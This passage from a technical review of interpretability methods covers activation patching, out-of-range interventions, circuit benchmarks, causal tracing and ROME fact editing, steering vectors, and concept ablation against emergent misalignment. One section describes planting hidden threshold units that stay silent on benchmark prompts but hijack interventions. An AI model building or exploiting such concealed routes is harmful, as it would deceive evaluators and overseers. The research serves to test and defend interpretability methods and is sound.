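That figure depends on whether one rescales the remaining part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make h3 look worse, but the calculation gives an output of exactly 5 for both h3 and the misleading direction. Without rescaling, both outputs fall short of 5, at 1.8 and 2.6. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't distinguish good directions from misleading ones in this network, but this is because the network's output is a single number. In GPT-2, where a block outputs 768 numbers, the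 test does distinguish the two directions.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the experimental evidence is stronger. The direction in the block flipped only 4.2% of answers, while they often see accuracies around 85% in their own work, so they conclude that the search failed to find anything. They add that the logit difference can halve without changing the answer, for example when the correct name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. But on a typical prompt in this task, the correct name starts about 33 times as probable as the other, and cutting the logit difference by 46.7% would leave it only about 6 times as probable. That is a large effect for a block that normally does almost nothing. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts such as the city of the Eiffel Tower, because each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts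 and may therefore only return the other prompt's answer.

The two groups mostly agree about what the patch does but draw different conclusions from it. The direction in the block gives some control over the output, but it is a poor explanation of why the unpatched model chose the right name, because replacing everything in the block, including that direction, didn't move the model towards the other name.

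### Interventions outside the natural range

Patching h3 also puts the three-unit network in a state that no input produces, (1, 0, 5), but few people would object to that patch. So leaving the natural range doesn't by itself discredit an intervention. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) asked how often interventions leave that range and when this matters.

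Grant and colleagues examined three common methods of changing activations. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations. Another replaces activations with their reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation using a few features from a large set. The third is a version of Distributed Alignment Search. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural activations differ from each other. Grant and colleagues also prove that swapping individual coordinates between natural activations must eventually produce one outside the natural range, unless natural activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. For example, if they fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it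 is 1.41 from the centre.

A departure is harmless for many purposes if it has no effect on later layers. This happens when the departure is along a direction that the next weight matrix sends to zero, or when it changes only a part of a value that later layers don't use. For example, if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, changing it from 5 to 2 makes no difference, even if 2 never occurs alongside the other activations. A departure is harmful, which they call "pernicious", if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind.

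Their example has four activations, a, b, c and d, that feed three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units sum to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural states. The average of the A states minus the average of the B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and an experimenter adds this difference to each B state to turn it into an A.

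| State | a, b, c, d | Units 1, 2, 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions succeed, but the first does so entirely through unit 3, which is zero in every natural state. Someone who saw only the sums would miss this and count the two interventions as equally good evidence.

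A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. After the first intervention, a signal above 0.75 makes the network answer C, whereas without the intervention a signal below 1 never does. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would see nothing wrong.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure from natural activations is harmful depends on the claim being made. Unit 3 doesn't undermine the claim that adding this difference makes the network answer A, but it does undermine the claim that the network normally recognises A's that way. They reduced the departures by training Distributed Alignment Search to stay near natural activations, and in a small artificial task the resulting alignments worked better on a held-out group of classes. But they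 had no general way to tell which departures were harmful.

### Planting hidden routes in language models

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made this testable by adding hidden routes to four language models: GPT-2 small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. In one of their two tasks, the model chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

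Each planted unit sits in a layer after the intervention and computes

activation = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to that layer's feedforward block, u is a fixed direction, and b is a threshold just above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. If that highest value is 4.0, b might be 4.3. The unit is then zero on every benchmark prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes u·x to 5.3 gives the unit an activation of 1. Liu and Chen set the strength of most units so that exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation moves the logit difference by about 3, which is often enough to change the answer.

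They planted 24 units at a time, in four versions:

| Version | How the planted units affect the answer |
|---|---|
| Silent | They write directly to the residual stream |
| Hijack | They drive one existing neuron that affects the answer |
| Distributed | They drive 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | They drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its natural range |

For each intervention, Liu and Chen compared the logit difference with the planted units on and off. If the intervention gave the intended answer only with the units on, it had worked through the planted units, which was the wrong route. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 combinations of model, task, layers and version of the planted units. The interventions included ordinary patches, average differences added at various strengths, and several forms of Distributed Alignment Search.

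### Which tests found the planted routes

On Liu and Chen's pronoun task, wrong-route successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, so distance from natural activations was a poor warning sign. Liu and Chen measured this with AUC-ROC, which here is the chance that a random wrong-route success lies farther from its nearest natural activation than a random genuine success does. The scores were between 0.21 and 0.46, while guessing would score 0.5. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can trigger a planted unit, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

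The same distance scores much higher when failed interventions are included. For silent units in GPT-2 on the pronoun task, it scored 0.74 at finding the interventions that the planted units dominated when tested on all interventions, but 0.38 when tested only on successful ones. The lower figure matters more because researchers usually draw conclusions from interventions that worked.

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the intervention. It reruns the model but keeps every later feedforward neuron at the final position within the range it has on natural prompts that lead to the same answer:

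score = margin lost when the neurons stay in range / typical natural margin

The margin is the logit difference in favour of the chosen answer. The score is 1 if, for example, an intervention produces a margin of 4, the restricted rerun gives 0.5, and the typical margin is 3.5. A second version first moves each layer's activations towards a combination that resembles nearby natural activations. The table shows AUC-ROC on the pronoun task, from the lowest of the four models to the highest.

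| Version of the planted units | Distance to nearest natural activation | Each neuron kept in range | Combination also made natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.38 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Hijack | 0.25–0.40 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Distributed | 0.31–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| In-range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |

The high scores on the first three versions are partly due to how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-route success. A silent unit's natural range is zero, so keeping it in range switches it off, which is close to their definition of success. The in-range version is harder and more informative. Two neurons may each often reach 1 but never do so together, and checking each one separately would miss a route that depends on both. Making the combination natural helped on the Pythia models, but it scored only 0.57 on GPT-2 and 0.48 on Qwen.

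The individual figures are also less stable than they appear in the table. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-route successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and some AUC-ROC scores changed by up to 0.21.

### Learned directions seek out shortcuts

Distributed Alignment Search adjusts a direction until patching it gives the right answers, so it may settle on any route that produces them. When silent, hijack or distributed units were planted for the pronoun task, 81–100% of the method's successes came mainly from those units. On the verb task, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 17–76% in the larger models.

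Training the direction on the original model didn't fully prevent this. When Liu and Chen applied such directions at up to four times their normal strength, the planted units dominated 31–77% of the successes on the pronoun task. Even a genuine direction can therefore work through the wrong route if it is applied too strongly.

In another experiment, the search could not use the direction it had found in the original model or the 32 directions in which activations vary most. It still succeeded on 8–26% of prompts in the pronoun task, mostly through planted units. A researcher who knew only the success rate might have reported a second representation of gender.

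In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers helped the unrestricted search. On the pronoun task, the share of its successes that depended mainly on planted units fell from nearly all to under 5%, while its success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But in the restricted search, at least 92% of the remaining successes still came from silent, hijack or distributed units. The penalty seems to work when a genuine direction is available to the search.

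### Networks built from known programs

Planted units leave most of the model's own mechanism unknown, so another approach is to build the entire mechanism. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known exactly. But most of the resulting weights and activations are zero, and each feature is stored separately, so a method that works on these networks may fail on trained ones.

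Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train more realistic networks to follow a known circuit. They assign each step of the circuit to a component, such as an attention head, and train the network to give the answers that the circuit predicts under interchange interventions. Components outside the circuit can still affect the answer, so they also swap those components' activations between inputs and penalise any change in the answer. They train the network until it passes both kinds of test on every validation example.

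The resulting benchmark has 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified indirect object circuit. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare circuit-finding methods. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand showed no clear difference between the two. The simple form of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the interventions, did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several points was about as good as ACDC.

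This ranking may not carry over to ordinary models. The gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because of the strict training, which would put gradient methods at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues describe their networks as a worst case, meaning that a method that fails on them will not work on large models. That seems too strong if a method can fail because of how the networks were made. Even the known circuits depend somewhat on the type of ablation, because components outside them have no effect when replaced with their averages, but some do when set to zero.

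Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods on four ordinary language models and one model with a known circuit. For the known circuit they can check which connections a method identifies correctly. For the others they can only check behaviour, which they score as

faithfulness = (LD of the circuit − LD with everything ablated) / (LD of the full model − LD with everything ablated)

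They calculate faithfulness for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. One summary score is higher when faithfulness is high across these sizes, and another measures the average distance of faithfulness from 1. If a circuit scores 1.4 at one size and 0.6 at another, its average is 1, which looks perfect, but its average distance from 1 is 0.4.

On this benchmark, Distributed Alignment Search was the best method for locating variables, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which methods that used non-linear functions during training were substantially better at locating variables. Sutter and colleagues' results make this improvement hard to interpret. However, the private test set for the indirect object task contains new names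 and objects, so maps that memorised the old ones should score poorly on it.

### When several circuits fit

Researchers can test every possible circuit in a very small network. Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks trained on simple logical functions, and found that many different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour equally well.

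A three-unit example shows how this can happen. Suppose that x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and that the network should answer yes if either is 1:

h1 = x1, h2 = x2, h3 = x1 + x2

answer = yes if h1 + h2 + h3 is more than 0.5, otherwise no

Of the seven ways to keep at least one unit and set the others to zero, five give the right answer on every input, including keeping h3 alone and keeping h1 with h2. These two circuits share no units, yet both would get a perfect faithfulness score.

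An intervention can reveal what each circuit leaves out. For the input (1, 0), setting h3 to zero changes the answer of the circuit that contains only h3, but the full network still outputs yes because of h1. For the input (0, 0), setting h3 to 1 makes the full network output yes, which the circuit of h1 and h2 can't explain. Both interventions break the rule that h3 equals h1 + h2, which holds for every natural input. The two circuits always agree when the activations obey that rule, so the only experiments that can distinguish them put the network in states it never reaches by itself. Avoiding all such states would therefore also rule out some useful tests. Here it would be more accurate to report that the network has two sufficient routes than to choose one as "the" circuit.

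### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

When researchers know the correct mechanism, they can also tell whether a true experimental result is described in a misleading way. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it and removed transistors one at a time.

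Removing some transistors stopped only one of the games. Engineers know how the 6502 works, and its transistors do small general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers. A game fails when it needs a job that the chip can no longer do. The experiment correctly shows that Donkey Kong depended on a certain transistor, but someone who knew nothing about the chip might wrongly conclude that the transistor was specific to that game.

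An ablation study that covers only one task carries the same risk. A head that matters for identifying indirect objects may do something much more general, so it was useful that Wang and colleagues also tested their induction heads on repeated random sequences. The comparison with a chip has limits, since engineers designed the 6502 in reusable parts and nobody designed the parts of a language model. But the same mistake is possible in both, because it comes from naming a part after the only behaviour the experimenter measured.

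### Searching ordinary models for hidden routes

Tests with planted routes show which mistakes are possible, but not how common they are in ordinary models. The 81–100% figure for Distributed Alignment Search depends on how strong Liu and Chen made the planted units, and an unmodified model may have no shortcut as easy to find.

Liu and Chen therefore also searched the unmodified models. They counted successful interventions that lost more than one typical margin when later neurons had to stay in range. For standard patches, average differences and ordinary Distributed Alignment Search, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task. They then ran the restricted searches that had found many planted routes. In the larger Pythia model, a search barred from only one main direction and the direction already found still succeeded on 24–33% of prompts, but none of its 2,232 successes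 depended on out-of-range neurons. The model's own signal probably extends over more directions than the search had to avoid.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the verb task, the same restricted search at the last token produced 154 successes, 49 of which depended on out-of-range neurons. On the pronoun task, 10 of 71 successes did. These neurons are active on natural prompts, but the intervention drove them beyond their usual values. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm the route without planted units to switch off. Later layers may also react when neurons are held in range, which could make the answer seem more dependent on those neurons than it is.

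In the planted models, the same criterion caught 80–94% of wrong-route successes when individual neurons left their natural range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within it. Finding none in 2,232 is therefore good evidence against wrong routes that push individual neurons out of range, but almost no evidence against those that keep every neuron within it. The test also ignores routes through attention heads.

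"Natural" has a narrow meaning in all of these experiments. Liu and Chen measured each neuron's range on the same templated sentences they used for the interventions. A neuron that looks out of range after "The keys near the cabinet" might reach the same value in a news story or a piece of code. If so, the intervention would have used a mechanism the model does have, but on a kind of sentence where it normally plays no part.

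## Changing behaviour by steering, editing and repair

Someone who only wants a model to behave differently may not mind if an intervention works through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, as long as it keeps working and causes little damage elsewhere. Knowing the normal mechanism should still help them choose which part to change. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on facts, which are easy to state, trace and replace.

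### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. Run "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store every activation.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so that the model no longer answers "Seattle".
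3. Repeat the noisy run with one stored activation put back, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feedforward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

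They then tried to rewrite facts in those blocks with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the second weight matrix of a feedforward block, W, as a memory. The neuron activations at the end of the subject's name form a key, k\*, and the vector that the block adds to the stream, Wk\*, is the value stored under that key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a new value v\* and changes the matrix:

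W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*) · k\*)

The matrix C records how strongly ordinary text uses each combination of neurons. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*. Any other key k also receives part of the change:

share of the change = ((C⁻¹k\*) · k) / ((C⁻¹k\*) · k\*)

Suppose a block has two neurons, k\* is (1, 1), and ordinary text uses the second neuron more, so that C has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* is (1, 0.25). A subject with the key (1, 0) receives 80% of the change, and one with the key (0, 1) receives 20%. Without C, each would receive 50%. The formula therefore puts most of the unwanted change on the neuron that ordinary text uses less.

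Gradient descent optimises v\* to make the model answer "Paris" to the edited prompt, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".

Meng and colleagues wrote CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, to test ROME. The table shows results for 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL. The first two numeric columns give the share of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one. The last gives the share of similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, for which it still assigned a higher probability to the true answer.

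| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND (a second network predicts the weight changes) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine. The edit didn't change its description of the physicist Robert Millikan, whom it had already called an astronomer. The edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's most famous landmark.

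Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. They took this as evidence that they had found where and how the model stores facts.

### Tracing results and the success of edits

That agreement was between averages. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked it fact by fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

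rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the probability from 2% to 90% scores 0.90. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should score higher at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

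These two percentages overstate the case against tracing. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so scores hardly varied between facts and tracing had little to explain. Hase and colleagues' further experiments are more convincing. They used four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing a true fact, strengthening one, and making the model answer correctly despite the noise that tracing adds to the prompt. On average, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance. Much was left to explain, but tracing accounted for at most another 3.2% of the variance. Even for the noisy prompts, where tracing helped most consistently, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

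### Why the two come apart

Hase and colleagues' main explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If three layers each add 2 to the logit for "Seattle", an edit to a fourth layer that adds 10 to the logit for "Paris" will change the answer without changing the other three contributions. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The way ROME chooses v\* makes this likely, since gradient descent looks for any vector that makes the later layers produce "Paris", whether or not that vector replaces the old record.

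They also argue that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing finds activations that carry enough information to restore an answer. Editing requires finding where a change to the weights will best alter the answer on ordinary prompts without causing damage elsewhere. When later layers compensate, the results of tracing and editing can differ even more.

The layer that tracing identifies also depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three different sentences and found the peak at layers 16, 12 and 20. For two nearly identical sentences about the Space Needle, the peaks were at layers 18 and 14. These are single examples, but they raise a problem for anyone using a trace to choose which layer to edit, because the edit has to work for every wording.

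Tracing is still useful. Hase and colleagues credit it with showing that the last token of the subject's name matters, and ROME works better when applied at that token than at others. Their negative result concerns the choice of which layer to edit for a given fact.

### What later work found

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work on other models that again found the choice of layer to be a better predictor of success than the tracing score. The paper instead proposes choosing layers using the gradients for both the old and new answers.

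In some models, tracing effects and edit success do agree. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation between tracing effects and edit success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. A faulty trace is an unlikely explanation for the result in Dream, because tracing, ablation and gradient methods all pointed to the same layers. Edits to Dream kept working in many layers where the tracing effects had already faded, as one would expect if edits can override other layers.

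For models that take audio as well as text, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at the layers and words where tracing showed larger effects. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small gain in a model that takes images. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% in the last three layers. On a harder test of generalisation, the scores were 75.0% and 70.9% respectively.

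These favourable results, like those of Meng and colleagues, compare averages over many facts, so they don't contradict Hase and colleagues. Tracing can evidently show roughly where edits tend to work in some models, but it hasn't helped much in tailoring an edit to a particular fact.

A fuller account of the mechanism may be a better guide to where to edit than a score. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact from those that merely affect the output when patched. Edits confined to the lookup components carried over better to other question formats, and the old facts were harder to train back in. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly used tracing to choose which layers to edit. In GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their largest effects in layers 2–4, and instances of the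 rule in layers 13–15, so the method edits the two ranges separately.

A fact may also be stored too diffusely for any single site to be the right one to edit. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact. Neurons also serve several facts. One in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes to the answer "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so anyone editing it to change one answer would have to check the other.

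### Steering with a vector

An edit changes the weights for good. Steering leaves them alone and adds a vector to the activations while the model runs:

h_new = h + α·v

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is its strength. The simplest way to get v is to run the model on examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't, and subtract the averages:

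v = average of h on examples with the behaviour − average of h on examples without it

If the average activation is (4, 1) on polite replies and (1, 2) on rude ones, then v is (3, −1), and steering the state (2, 2) with strength 0.5 gives (3.5, 1.5). Researchers have built such vectors for character traits, topics and styles, and auditors use steering to test models before release. Other methods find v by gradient descent or take it from the features of a sparse autoencoder.

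The strength of a steering vector is hard to set. Too little has no visible effect, and too much makes the text repetitive or incoherent. This is partly because transformer layers rescale the residual stream before using it. If the stream has a length of 100 and the researcher adds a perpendicular vector of the same length, the sum has a length of about 141. Rescaling it to 100 shrinks everything the stream already carried to 71% of its former size. A large steering vector can also push the activations of later neurons outside their normal range.

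AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, measures this trade-off. A language model rates each steered reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low. For example, a strongly steered reply rated 2, 1 and 0.5 scores 0.86, while a gently steered one rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5.

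### How reliable steering is

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was an early and influential warning that steering can be unreliable. Daniel Tan and colleagues built vectors from pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions about many behaviours, then measured the effect on each question separately. The effect varied widely, and on some questions the vector pushed the model the wrong way. Some of the variation came from accidental features of the examples, such as whether the desired answer was option A or B, which the subtraction had put into the vector along with the behaviour. The vectors often still worked when the researchers changed the prompt, but for several behaviours they failed after ordinary changes.

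These models were small by current standards, and the methods have improved since, but a steering vector that works well on average can still have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs.

AxBench tested whether steering works better than telling the model what to do in a prompt. It used 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Prompting worked best, fine-tuning came second, and features from sparse autoencoders did badly. Differences between average activations worked much better for detecting a concept in text than for producing it, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept may be poor for steering.

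*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers an explanation for the poor result with sparse autoencoders. Some features are active when a concept occurs in the input, others change what the model writes, and few do both. A feature chosen by reading the passages that activate it therefore often has little influence on the output. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering scores. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, the selected features reached 90.7% of the score of the best method that works on activations, and at layer 31 they scored highest.

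Even features that seem to concern the output can be hard to tell apart. In a May 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar short descriptions. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all appeared to be about blue. The researchers could distinguish them only by looking more closely at the passages that activated them and at their later effects.

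### Newer comparisons with prompting and training

Prompting no longer clearly outperforms steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an intervention to imitate how a prompt changes a model's activations. On the layer-20 part of AxBench, the intervention beat prompting and several forms of fine-tuning in both Gemma models. It beat prompting because the replies expressed the concept more strongly, but in the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant to the question. The paper also found that combining steering with prompting made models follow instructions better than prompting alone, although some models became less coherent.

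The results of these comparisons depend partly on how researchers choose the steering strength. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which reports that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines, tries 20 strengths for every feature and picks the best, while a prompt has no strength to tune. Giving each feature its own strength is reasonable, but the best of 20 scores will overstate how well the feature works unless the chosen strength is then tested on new instructions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) guards against a related problem by choosing the setting for each concept using the other 499 concepts. With settings chosen this way, an adapter that shifts the model's activations scored close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weight matrices.

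Shone and Dunlap reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026) that single neurons steer openly available models about as well as trained methods do. A feedforward neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by its activation, so that vector can serve as v without training or labelled examples. To find a suitable neuron, they used the passages that activate each one most, an automatic description of it, and a readout of its vector's effect on the output. An AI agent or a simple similarity search then chose the neuron.

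This is some of the better evidence that interpreting a mechanism can help control a model, because the search relied on what each neuron does, without learning from steering examples. It also suggests why earlier attempts with neurons had disappointing results, since many described a neuron only by the text that activates it. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

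### Repairs guided by a mechanism

The clearest example of a repair based on a known circuit uses the indirect object circuit. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Jack Merullo and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Medium answers questions about coloured objects. A prompt might list an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup, then ask for the colour of the textbook. The model answered correctly 49.6% of the time, and most of its wrong answers were other colours from the list.

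Merullo and colleagues found that about 78% of the attention heads in the circuit for the colour task also belonged to the circuit for indirect objects. The main difference was that the inhibition heads, which stop the name movers from copying the wrong name, did little on the colour task, so the movers could copy a wrong colour. When the researchers changed the attention of four middle-layer heads to make them inhibit the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as expected from the indirect object circuit.

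The intervention targeted a specific diagnosed fault, and the change in the later heads supports that diagnosis. But the repair was unfinished, because the experimenters chose which colours the heads should attend to and so had to know the wrong answers beforehand. In a working repair, the network would have to identify the wrong answers itself.

In 2026, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out a more practical repair. Researchers asked it to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics, and mentioned that the small model might be getting stuck in loops. Astra read samples of its output and confirmed the fault. It then wrote short artificial texts with and without repetition, used them to compute a direction for looping, and changed the feedforward weights at chosen places. The small model became considerably better at mathematics without training.

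Many readers took this as a new way of programming weights directly. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. The algebra is short. If a is the vector of neuron activations and the edit adds a product v sᵀ to the weight matrix W, then

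(W + v sᵀ) a = W a + (s · a) v

The block's output moves along v by an amount that s and a determine. ROME's change to a weight matrix has the same form, so editing and steering are more alike than their names suggest. Wang, Hsu and colleagues improved the repair further by training s, the part that detects when to push. Knowing what the fault was helped, but they found that the short artificial texts gave a much better direction than the small model's own looping answers, where the fault had actually occurred.

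Researchers can also write a mechanism from scratch. *Kolpona* (2026) describes hand-written neurons for models that generate code for hardware design. In each neuron, one vector determines when it is active, another what it measures and a third which tokens it promotes. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the method adds 128 blank neurons to every feedforward block and writes only into those, so removing them restores the original model exactly. In a smaller model, it overwrites neurons that are rarely very active, so any change in performance combines the loss of the old neurons with the effect of the new ones.

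### Removing a concept during training

Interventions can also shape what a model learns. Fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model more than its trainers intended. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained only to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Trainers usually respond by changing the training data, but they may not have suitable data or may not know which questions the model will answer badly.

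Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed another remedy in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, published in 2025. They look for directions in the activations that seem to represent unwanted concepts, and delete them throughout fine-tuning. For a direction d of length 1, the deletion is

h_new = h − (h · d) d

If h is (3, 4) and d is (0, 1), deleting the part of h along d leaves (3, 0). Later layers then receive nothing along d, so training can't lower the loss by using that concept, and the model has to fit the examples another way. After training, the model runs without the deletion.

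This method cut harmful answers from emergent misalignment about tenfold with the same training data, and the model still did the trained task about as well. It also reduced unwanted generalisation in two other tasks. It needed no examples of the questions on which the model would later misbehave, which makes it one of the few interventions to have changed behaviour on a new kind of input in a way chosen beforehand. The researchers had to recognise and block a concept that training might exploit, but they did not need to know the circuit that produces harmful answers. A model could still learn the same behaviour through directions that nobody had found.

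### What successful control shows

Researchers often support a claim about where a behaviour resides in a network by intervening there and showing that the behaviour changes. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how strong this evidence is. They adapted methods for training whole models to find the best edit at a given location. In a case where the usual evidence for one location looked strong, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as training the full model. They conclude that a successful edit by itself provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour.

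Editing at random locations is a demanding control that is easy to run. Hase and colleagues' results already included a similar comparison for factual edits, since ROME scored above 96% at nearly every layer they tried. Someone who edited only layer 6 and saw a score of 99% might have wrongly concluded that the layer was special.

A steering vector can mislead researchers in the same way about what a direction represents. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending only on the vector's strength. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but together steer towards an unrelated one. If directions represented concepts as simply as many researchers assume, strengthening a vector would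 produce more of the same concept, and adding two vectors would produce both concepts.

Thresholds in later layers are enough to make a steering vector's main effect change with its strength, α. Suppose one later neuron promotes sad words by max(0, α − 1) and another promotes French words by 4·max(0, α − 5). At a strength of 3, the two effects are 2 and 0, so the text becomes sad. At a strength of 8, they are 7 and 12, so the French effect is larger. Someone who tested only the lower strength would label the vector "sadness".

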